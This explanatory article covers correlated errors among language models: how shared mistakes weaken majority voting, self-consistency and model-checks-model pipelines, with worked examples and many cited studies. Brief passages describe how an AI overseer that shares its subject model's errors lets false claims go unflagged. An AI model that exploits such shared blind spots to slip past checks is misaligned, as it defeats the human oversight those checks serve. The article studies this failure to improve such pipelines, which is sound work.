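# Correlated errors among language models, and what they do to pipelines that assume independence

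## What are correlated errors, and where do pipelines assume independence?

Two language models have correlated errors when they tend to get the same questions wrong. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers now often combine many model calls in one system, where some calls produce answers and others vote on them or check them. Like getting a second medical opinion or carrying a spare engine, this relies on two fallible sources seldom failing together. When sources do tend to fail together, an extra one adds less information than it seems to. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones.

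### A small pipeline

Suppose a firm wants to know whether it qualifies for a tax credit. A program splits the question into three subquestions: whether the firm belongs to an eligible sector, whether it spent the money in the right year, and whether it spent enough. One model call answers each subquestion, and a second call accepts or rejects each answer. If all three answers pass, the program reports a single confidence figure.

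Suppose each answering call is right 90% of the time, and each checking call gives the right verdict 90% of the time. The program calculates that an answer is wrong but accepted with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and right and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%. Three accepted answers are all right with probability 0.988³, so the program reports a confidence of 96%.

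Both multiplications require independence. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities only if they are independent. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that the checker is no more likely to err on a wrong answer than on a right one. Cubing 0.988 assumes that a mistake about the sector doesn't change the probability of a mistake about the year. Now suppose that the checker accepts half of the wrong answers, while its verdicts are still right 90% of the time overall. An accepted answer is then right with probability 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. Even if the three subanswers remain independent of one another, the probability that all three are right is about 84%. The risk of a wrong result is more than four times as high, even though no part of the system has become less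 accurate.

A few terms help distinguish the two multiplications. An *item* is one question, claim or case put to a model, with an answer that counts as correct. A *pipeline* is a system that builds one final answer from the outputs of several model calls. Each call is a *component*, even if several go to the same model. *Serial steps* are components that must all be right for the final answer to be right, like the three answering calls above. *Redundant components* do the same job, so one can make up for another's failure. Voters on a panel are the clearest example, but a checker also counts because it judges the same item as the call it checks.

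### Where working systems rely on it

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies the probabilities of subanswers, in this case to estimate whether an AI agent has completed its task. A model divides the claim of success into sub-claims. For a repaired program, these might be that the reported bug is gone and that no new defects have appeared. Separate calls then give each sub-claim a probability, and the product of these is the reported confidence. King and colleagues call the product an approximation. It is exact only if the sub-claims are independent given the record of the agent's work. The exact rule would multiply the probability of the first sub-claim by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. When sub-claims overlap, the plain product counts the same doubt several times and comes out too low; other forms of dependence can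 make it too high. Even so, the product matched observed success rates better than the other rules they tried that need no training data.

Drawing problems from different subjects does not guarantee independence either. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a model that attempts two problems in a single run. Multiplying its success rates on the separate problems to get the probability that it solves both requires two conditions. The model must solve each problem as often in the joint run as it would alone, and its successes on the two problems must be independent within that run. Choosing different subjects establishes neither condition.

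Reliance on agreement is more common and less often stated. Many evaluation pipelines trust an answer when several judges agree on it or when one model gives it repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this practice on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It used 50 answers per question that student experimenters had drawn from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. On questions where at least 80% of the answers matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The result comes from one model, and not a recent one, but it shows that an answer a model gives consistently can often be wrong.

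*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) considers oversight in which one model checks another. This setup assumes that the two models make different errors. If both accept the same false claim, which the paper calls *false agreement*, the error goes unflagged and the result looks the same as two correct verdicts.

### One hundred items, two components

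We can measure how much two components share their failures by comparing their shared misses with the number expected if their errors were independent. Suppose components A and B answer the same 100 multiple-choice items, and each misses 20. If their errors were independent, B would miss on average a fifth of the 20 items that A misses, or four. If the answer key shows 12 shared misses, that is three times the expected number.

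| Outcome | Items expected under independence | Items in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only A wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Only B wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

The *error correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the two components' scores, where a component scores 1 on each item it gets wrong and 0 on each item it gets right. For scores of 0 and 1, this is also called the phi coefficient. The numerator is the rate of shared errors minus the rate expected under independence, 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. The denominator is the product of the two standard deviations. Each is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the product is 0.16. The error correlation is therefore 0.08/0.16 = 0.5.

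B is wrong on 12 of the 20 items that A gets wrong (60%) and on 8 of the 80 that A gets right (10%). Because A and B have the same error rate, the difference between these two rates, 0.5, equals the correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues write the same relation the other way round, for error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation r:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The rate at which two components fail together is the rate independence predicts plus the amount correlation adds. It depends on accuracy as well as correlation, so components with low correlation can still fail together often. Two uncorrelated components that each miss 20% of items both fail on 4% of them, while two that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, both fail on only 2.6%.

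The error rates also limit how large the correlation can be. If one component misses 10% of items and the other misses 5%, both can miss at most 5% of the same items, which caps the correlation at about 0.69. At that maximum, the weaker component also makes every mistake the stronger one makes. This limit matters when comparing correlations between pairs with very different accuracies.

The correlation adds eight items to the top row of the table as well as the bottom row, so both components are right on 72 items instead of 64. This would help if A and B were serial steps answering two subquestions of each of 100 cases, because both steps would succeed more often than the product of their success rates. The same correlation does harm when the components are redundant, because redundancy was supposed to remove the shared misses.

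### How many votes is a correlated pair worth?

The correlation also gives an exchange rate between correlated votes and independent ones. Suppose k components, each right with probability p, vote on an item, and consider the share of votes that are correct. With independent votes, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/k, so it shrinks steadily as the panel grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance when the votes have an average pairwise correlation r: the same expression, multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)r. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would have this larger variance:

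effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For A and B this is 2/(1 + 0.5) = 1.33. The second component has added a third of a vote.

In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), three models from different companies made daily calls to buy or sell large US stocks. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which makes the three voters equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The correlation was this high because the models usually made the same call, and models that make the same call are necessarily right or wrong together. On days when all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were to buy at least 95% of the time.

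The formula uses only the average correlation, and it describes a panel well when all pairs are about equally correlated. In a panel of three identical copies of one model and a fourth, unrelated model, three of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have 0, so the average is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.6 votes. But the panel holds two separate opinions, and an equal vote gives one of them three times the weight of the other. To catch such cases, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a second estimate that does not need equal correlations. This estimate is the number of judges divided by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which measures how much of the variation runs along one common direction. For the panel of four, it gives 1.33, and the gap between 1.6 and 1.33 is a sign that the correlations may be too uneven for the formula. For the nine judges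 in Kohli's study, the two estimates were 2.18 and 2.16, so the formula worked well.

### When both are wrong, do they give the same answer?

An error correlation records whether models A and B were both wrong on an item, but not whether they gave the same wrong answer. A system that compares their answers will detect a conflict if A wrongly chooses the second of four options and B wrongly chooses the third, but not if both choose the second.

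Suppose models A and B give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12 questions they both miss. Their *agreement when both are wrong* is then 75%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They preferred it to overall agreement because two accurate models agree on many questions simply by being right.

Two components that miss the same question will sometimes choose the same wrong answer by chance. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two components that picked among them at random would agree on a third of their shared misses, or 4 of the 12. With ten options, they would agree on one in nine. When a set mixes questions with different numbers of options, the baseline is an average. Kim and colleagues put it at 12.7% for a collection in which more than 80% of the questions had ten options. A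 yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two components that both miss it must agree, and the measure is 100% for any pair.

These baselines assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose one wrong option receives 80% of all wrong answers to a question and the other two receive 10% each. When two components both err, they will then choose the same wrong option 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) even if their errors are otherwise independent. That is about twice the uniform baseline, and the 75% in the example is only 9 percentage points higher.

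*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) addresses this difficulty for repeated answers from one model by comparing the observed agreement on wrong answers with a series of progressively richer baselines. For the open-weight models in the study, nearly all of the wrong consensus was mechanical, meaning that the model was likely to give a particular wrong answer, so repeated sampling kept producing it. Wrong consensus does the same damage to a pipeline that relies on agreement whether or not it is mechanical, but the distinction matters for explaining the agreement and for judging whether a different model would have broken it.

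How much models' wrong answers differ depends heavily on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses agreement between separately trained models as a test of correctness. On 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the models never all gave the same wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question, they did so on 14% of questions.

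### Why raw agreement misleads

Components A and B agree on 81 of the 100 items, with both right on 72 and sharing a wrong answer on 9. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models, each 90% accurate, will agree on at least 81% of items by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The same raw agreement can therefore come from a correlated pair or from a more accurate independent pair, but the independent pair's agreed answers deserve much more trust. One in nine of the answers A and B agree on is wrong, compared with fewer than one in 200 for the independent pair if each item has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting.

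Adjusting agreement for chance does not fix this if the adjustment ignores the answer key. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for students in 100 items of mathematics tutoring dialogue. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the consensus of human raters was only 0.52 to 0.60. To a researcher who had only the models' labels, those labels would have seemed reliable.

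Each of the measures so far leaves something out, and which omission matters depends on the use.

| Measure | Value for A and B | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 81% | Whether the shared answers are right |
| Error correlation | 0.5 | Whether the wrong answers coincide |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 75% | How often both are wrong |
| Effective number of votes | 1.33 | Differences between pairs in a larger panel |

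Goel and colleagues make a similar comparison and propose their own measure, CAPA, which adjusts for accuracy, distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. However, no pairwise measure can fully determine how a larger group will behave. Zhang notes that pairwise correlations do not determine the accuracy of a three-way majority vote, and Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that they do not determine the all-wrong rate, the share of items that every model in a pool gets wrong.

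### Independence over items and independence given the item

A and B can have an error correlation of 0.5 without influencing each other. Suppose that a third of all items are hard, and that each component misses a hard item with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and never misses an easy one. Each component then misses 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% of all items, and both miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 12%. These are the proportions in the 100-item table, even though the two errors are independent on any particular item.

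Statisticians call errors *conditionally independent* if they are independent once a third fact, here the item, is held fixed. Difficulty is a *common cause*, a single factor that makes several components fail together. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends its main analysis to questions of varying difficulty by assuming that answers are independent given a single question but correlated across questions. Liu models a panel in much the same way.

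Measurements support the picture, at least for components that do not communicate. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight model configurations answered each of 20 prompts 100 times, judging whether a given response was unsafe. The correlation between two configurations' answers was between −0.10 and 0.15 within a single prompt, but reached 0.69 when all the prompts were pooled. One of the 20 prompts failed a test of joint independence, which is the number expected by chance. The experiment is small, and it measures correlations between answers rather than errors, but the two are identical within a prompt because the correct answer is constant.

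*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a much larger experiment. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, and measured the size of each error in powers of ten. Across items, the errors in two answers from the same model had a typical correlation of 0.906. Almost no correlation remained (−0.010 to 0.032) after they subtracted the model's average error on the item in a given run. For one model, however, the remaining correlation rose to 0.65 when they held only the item fixed and let the run vary. This happened because different runs had used different versions of the prompt, so wording can also be a common cause of errors.

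Whether a pipeline correctly estimates the chance of a double failure depends on which probabilities it multiplies. If its designer knew that an item was hard, 0.6 × 0.6 would give the right chance, 36%. Using only the average error rate, 0.2 × 0.2 gives 4%, which is wrong for hard items, for easy items and for the mixture. Multiplying average rates requires independence over items, which conditional independence given the item does not guarantee. Conditional independence is also a weak property. A model that always returns the same answer to the same item satisfies it trivially, because its answer cannot vary once the item is fixed.

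A rough measure of item difficulty explains little of the correlation between judges' errors. Kohli sorted items into three levels by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors among items of the same level. If difficulty in this sense were the only common cause, the correlation would have stayed about the same. Instead, it fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so the judges were failing together on particular items far more than the difficulty of those items for people would explain.

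## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Models from different companies give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. Researchers have found this on exam questions, in ratings of job applicants and in rough numerical estimates. How much more often depends on the task, the choice of models and how chance is defined.

In an early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) used public records of 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro to measure how often models gave the same wrong answer. For each pair of models, Bradley took the questions both had missed and compared the number of matching answers with the number expected from random picks. Every pair exceeded chance by at least 2.97 standard deviations, and the median excess was 13.15. These scores leave little doubt that the excess is real, but they don't directly show how large it is, because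 they also grow with the number of questions, and the median pair had about 4,600 missed questions in common.

### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistake. Their largest dataset came from a leaderboard (a public ranking of models by test score) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with the 500 most accurate models, dropped those without usable records, and kept at most five from any individual who adapts other people's models. This left 349 models, each with answers to 12,032 questions. A second dataset came from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard that includes many proprietary models. It held 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each.

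When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random picks. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the random baseline. A few pairs almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

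For their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well each of 60 resumes fit each of 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because every model's error contains the same human rating. If the human rated a resume too low, all the models seem to rate it too high. Even if two models and the human rater each misjudged the resumes independently and by similar amounts, the two models' errors would have a correlation of 0.5.

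### Do more accurate models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues also used a regression to estimate which pairs agree most when both are wrong. They controlled for a shared developer and, on Hugging Face, a shared base architecture, both of which raise agreement. The table gives the agreement their coefficients predict for pairs that share neither. Strong and weak models are one standard deviation above and below the leaderboard's average accuracy.

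| Pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 45% | 74% |
| One strong, one weak | 38% | 58% |
| Both weak | 39% | 52% |

On both leaderboards, errors are most similar when both models are strong, though the pattern is much clearer on Helm. On Hugging Face, two weak models agree slightly more than a strong and a weak one, so similar accuracy also matters there.

Strong models could produce this result without sharing a flaw, because a strong model can rule out the implausible options, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. Suppose two models each narrow a ten-option question to the right answer and the same two wrong ones, and then guess. When both are wrong, they will pick the same wrong answer half the time, compared with a ninth of the time if they had guessed among all ten options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct and that their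 measure does not account for this.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA, which stands for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. The calculation has three steps.

1. *Observed agreement.* For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add up the products. If one model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.35 + 0.03 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.40. This is the chance that one answer drawn from each model would match. The observed agreement is the average over all questions.
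2. *Chance agreement.* Take the average probability that each model puts on the correct option, a₁ and a₂. Two independent models with these averages, which spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, would agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1) on a question with n options.
3. *The ratio.* CAPA is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement.

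A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1. When probabilities are unavailable, each model's chosen option counts as having probability 1. Components A and B from the 100-item example were each right on 80 items and gave the same answer on 81. With four options per item, their chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so their CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.45.

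Because CAPA uses probabilities, it responds to confidence as well as to shared mistakes. Two copies of a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong options 0.1 have a CAPA of 0, because their observed and chance agreement are both 0.52. If stronger models put more of their probability on a single option, that can raise their CAPA. Equal scores can also hide different degrees of dependence. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows this for yes-or-no decisions, where one pooled score also mixes shared errors on good cases with shared errors on bad ones.

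Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then averaged each model's CAPA with the models in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend also appeared within individual subject categories and with other measures of similarity, so CAPA's use of probabilities probably doesn't explain it.

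### How much of the agreement is question difficulty?

Neither study's baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a baseline that does. (Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each result from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, and then measured the remaining correlation. It was much smaller than under the earlier baselines, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

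Differences in difficulty can make models fail together even if hard questions, as a group, show no more similarity between models than easy ones. Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, but that result does not rule out an important effect.

However, the reanalysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it does not show that the models are independent. If every model in the data has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, almost no correlation remained, but correlation among those models appeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that any pattern of joint success and failure is compatible with independence, given a rich enough set of hidden factors, so whether agreement is excessive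 depends on the chosen baseline.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects they were good at. They concluded that difficulty does not explain all of the shared behaviour there. The models on the Helm leaderboard were too alike to show whether the same was true of them.

For someone building a pipeline, much of this dispute is about why models fail together, not how often. The earlier example with one third hard items showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make components fail together more often than independence predicts. Jo and colleagues also gave each answer option its own difficulty, so their baseline already accounts for models choosing the same tempting wrong answer. A system that treats agreement as confirmation will still accept that answer.

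### Newer models

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both used models released before mid-2025. Studies from 2026 are consistent with the trend they reported but test it less directly.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models' readings of texts with those of people. Agreement beyond the expected level was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The newer models were also the larger, proprietary ones, so the comparison cannot separate age from capability. Models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor, so at least some of the convergence may be improvement rather than shared error.

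*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that newer models from OpenAI and Google agreed with each other more than older ones did, though not completely, when calculating a ratio that measures evasive language in transcripts. A major reason was that the newer models counted the length of the transcripts more accurately.

A direct test would compare the models' wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 recent models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. For A and B this share would be 9 of 28 items, or 32%. Their baseline for each pair comes from the wrong answers of the other 36 models, so it accounts for wrong options that models often choose.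 But it also includes any mistake that all the models share, so those mistakes don't count as agreement above the baseline. Their main analysis holds accuracy fixed, so it doesn't show whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy for the stronger models, which left few mistakes to compare.

Studies that report error correlations give widely different levels:

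- Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 when 15 open-weight models judged the same false claims.
- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems. The scores of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the others.
- Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation of 0.59 between single estimates from two different models on Fermi questions. It rose to 0.83 when they averaged each model's errors on an item, though a few items with extreme magnitudes inflated that figure, and more robust measures gave 0.64 to 0.67.

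These figures are not strictly comparable because the first two measure only whether an answer is right, while the third also measures how far off it is and in which direction. Even the lowest is high enough to matter. If two components each miss 20% of items, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the rate at which both fail, from 4% to 8%. A designer who needs the figure for a particular task has to measure it on that task.

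### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions without internet access. Their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on about three questions, and the chance of all 15 missing a given question would have been less than one in a billion. In fact, all 15 were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five.

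The study's figure for agreement on the same wrong option is 87%. If that is an average over pairs of models, random picks would give 33%. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random picks would give a higher figure, because that share is at least half when only two models fail.

A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. An equal vote can do worse than the best model even without correlated errors, because many weak models can outvote a strong one. But 15 independent models with these accuracies would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions, so correlation removed most of the benefit of voting. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy of all 15, which was 74.6%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without the answer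 key there is no way to know which one.

The strongest models gave the most similar answers. Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. But the grouping is based on raw agreement, which includes shared correct answers, so it is weak evidence that the strongest models share more mistakes.

### Forecasts that share an outcome

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to one noisy source.

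Two forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when their misjudgments are independent, because both errors include the same outcome. If a fair coin settles each question, and each forecaster independently misses the true probability of 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the coin contributes a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's error and misjudgment contributes 0.01. Only the coin is shared, so the correlation is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. Two forecasters who always answer 50% make identical errors, so their correlation is exactly 1.

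Real forecasts vary more than this, but the effect remains. Spiro takes the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, not from the people who answered these questions. The correlation among the Metaculus forecasters can be roughly estimated from their Brier score, which is the average squared error of a forecast. Averaging many people's forecasts largely cancels their individual errors and leaves the shared part, so the crowd's Brier score is close to the average product of two members' errors. Dividing it by a typical individual's score gives an approximate correlation.

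The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Even if the crowd's members had individually done no better than 0.25, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.084/0.25, or 0.34. If they had typically scored 0.15, it would be 0.56. These figures are rough, partly because Metaculus uses a weighted median rather than an average. But they suggest that 0.1 to 0.3 is too low an estimate of the correlation among human forecasters on these questions, and that Spiro's conclusion that the models' correlation is three to five times the human level does not hold.

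The models seem to share more error than the people did. Spiro's figures imply that the average product of two models' errors was about 0.14, compared with roughly 0.08 for the crowd. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation misses this shared mistake because it subtracts each model's average error. Some of the remaining difference may come from missing information, since the models received only a question's title and background, while people could follow the news.

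The three models were not interchangeable either. By the same figures, averaging their forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.161 for the best single model and 0.175 for a typical one.

### Can faulty answer keys explain the shared mistakes?

If an answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, a benchmark counts this as the same mistake. Bradley found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models missed. On seven of them, at least 36 of the models chose the same option. For six of those seven questions, the key was wrong or there was more than one correct answer.

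*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes earlier audits that found wrong labels throughout widely used test sets. MMLU, the source of the Helm questions, had enough wrong labels to change the ranking of models.

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5% of four-option questions, and two equally accurate models err independently and choose evenly among the wrong options. With a perfect key, their error correlation would be 0 and they would give the same wrong answer on 33% of the questions both miss. With the faulty key, both figures depend on the models' true accuracy.

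| True accuracy of both models | Apparent error correlation | Apparent agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 37% |
| 78% | 0.12 | 52% |
| 95% | 0.47 | 91% |

Faulty answer keys can make it look as though more accurate models err more alike. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so questions with faulty keys account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

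The objection is much weaker for the Hugging Face data. Goel and colleagues report accuracies of 41% and 51% for two well-known models on MMLU-Pro questions. With ten options and accuracies of 40% to 50%, an answer key that is wrong on 5% of questions raises the expected agreement from 11% to between 12% and 14%, far below the 42% that Kim and colleagues found. The objection is stronger for the Helm results, where an accuracy of 78% is realistic and the table's expected agreement of 52% is not far below the observed average of 60%.

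The best way to check whether faulty labels explain shared errors is to remove the suspect questions and measure again. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their Fermi questions as possible labelling errors. Removing them changed the models' average shared error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty labels were not the main source. If an audit flags questions because models disagree with the answer key, a person needs to check them, since a misconception shared by all the models would look the same as an error in the key.

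The Colombian law study looked for the likely cause of failure on its ten hardest questions. One had a flawed answer option, two relied on a document that the models had not received, and one concerned a court ruling issued after their training. Of the five questions that every model missed, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine and one needed the missing document. The correct answer to the other two was "both" or "none", and models tended to choose a specific option instead. Such problems could account for much of the all-wrong rate, but probably not for the 87% agreement, because at least one model erred on 210 of the 305 questions.

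## Do copies of one model repeat its mistakes?

Copies of one model usually repeat its mistakes, and do so more than different models do, as the error correlations on Fermi questions showed. But some mistakes vary from run to run, and asking the model several times can remove those.

### What changes between two runs

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Two runs with the same prompt start from the same probabilities and diverge once their random picks differ. One early difference can lead to a different answer, because each token depends on the ones before it.

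Runs can also differ in the wording of the question, the order of the answer options, or the examples and documents included in the prompt. Every run still uses the same weights, the numbers set during training, which together with the prompt determine how likely each answer is. If the weights and prompt make a wrong answer the most likely one, further runs will tend to repeat it.

### Voting among a model's own answers

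The usual way to combine runs is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It prompts a model to reason step by step, samples many answers, and returns the most common one. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The 56.5% baseline used a single answer per question, generated by always taking the most likely token.

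One problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. In the baseline answer, the model subtracted the 20 miles but not the 15 and got 40. In two of the sampled answers, it reached the correct 25 by different methods. Wang and colleagues proposed that correct lines of reasoning tend to lead to the same answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. If so, a vote can succeed even when most runs are wrong. For example, if 40% of runs give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 15%, the right answer will nearly always win a vote among 40 runs.

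They also found that 5 or 10 samples give most of the benefit. Taking more samples only makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model faces 100 questions of three kinds, and on any question of the third kind, its wrong runs all give the same answer.

| Questions | Chance that one run is right | Expected correct, one run | Expected correct, vote of very many runs |
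|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 60% | 18 | 30 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 | 0 |
| All 100 | 61% | 61 | 70 |

The vote corrects the slips on the second kind and removes the few lucky successes on the third.

As with hard and easy items, runs that are independent on every single question still fail together over the whole set. Here two runs are both wrong 29% of the time, compared with 0.39 × 0.39 = 15% under independence. In general, for two runs that are independent given the question:

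P(both wrong) = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across questions

The variance here is 0.139, which gives an error correlation of 0.58. By the formula for the effective number of votes, even an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to only 1/0.58, or about 1.7, independent votes.

### Thirty estimates worth 1.1

Fortuna and Bertalanič also used their Fermi data to measure how much of a model's error its copies repeat. They tested 15 open-weight models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on 529 questions. Each team consisted of 2 to 30 copies of one model with the same prompt, and each copy gave a first answer without seeing the others'. Each model answered each question about 350 times.

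Each answer's error, measured in powers of ten, is the sum of the model's average error on that question and a residual. Suppose the true value is 1,000 and three runs give 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000. The average error is 2 powers of ten, and the residuals are about −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The combined answer is the geometric mean, 100,000, which averages the errors in powers of ten. Averaging cancels the residuals, but the answer is still 100 times too high.

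To measure how much of the error is of each kind, Fortuna and Bertalanič compared A, the variance of a model's average error across questions, with B, the typical variance among its answers to one question. The shared fraction, A/(A + B), had a median of 0.906 across the models. This fraction equals the correlation between two answers from the same model, so it can be used in the formula for the effective number of votes. Thirty answers are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to hardly any more.

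In practice, a team of thirty reduced the average size of a single answer's error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. (A value of 1.10 answers corresponds to a 9% lower variance. The 1.7% refers to the average absolute error, with errors above five powers of ten counted as five.)

Dependence between teammates did not cause this poor result. Fortuna and Bertalanič built artificial teams by drawing at random from all of a model's answers to a question, and the real teams' errors were larger than the artificial teams' by a median of only 0.005 powers of ten. They also calculated that thirty answers would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if each answer's error had kept its size but had a random direction. The table gives average errors in powers of ten for four of the models.

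| Model | One answer | Thirty answers | Thirty answers, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 |
| Marin 8B | 2.50 | 2.37 | 0.57 |
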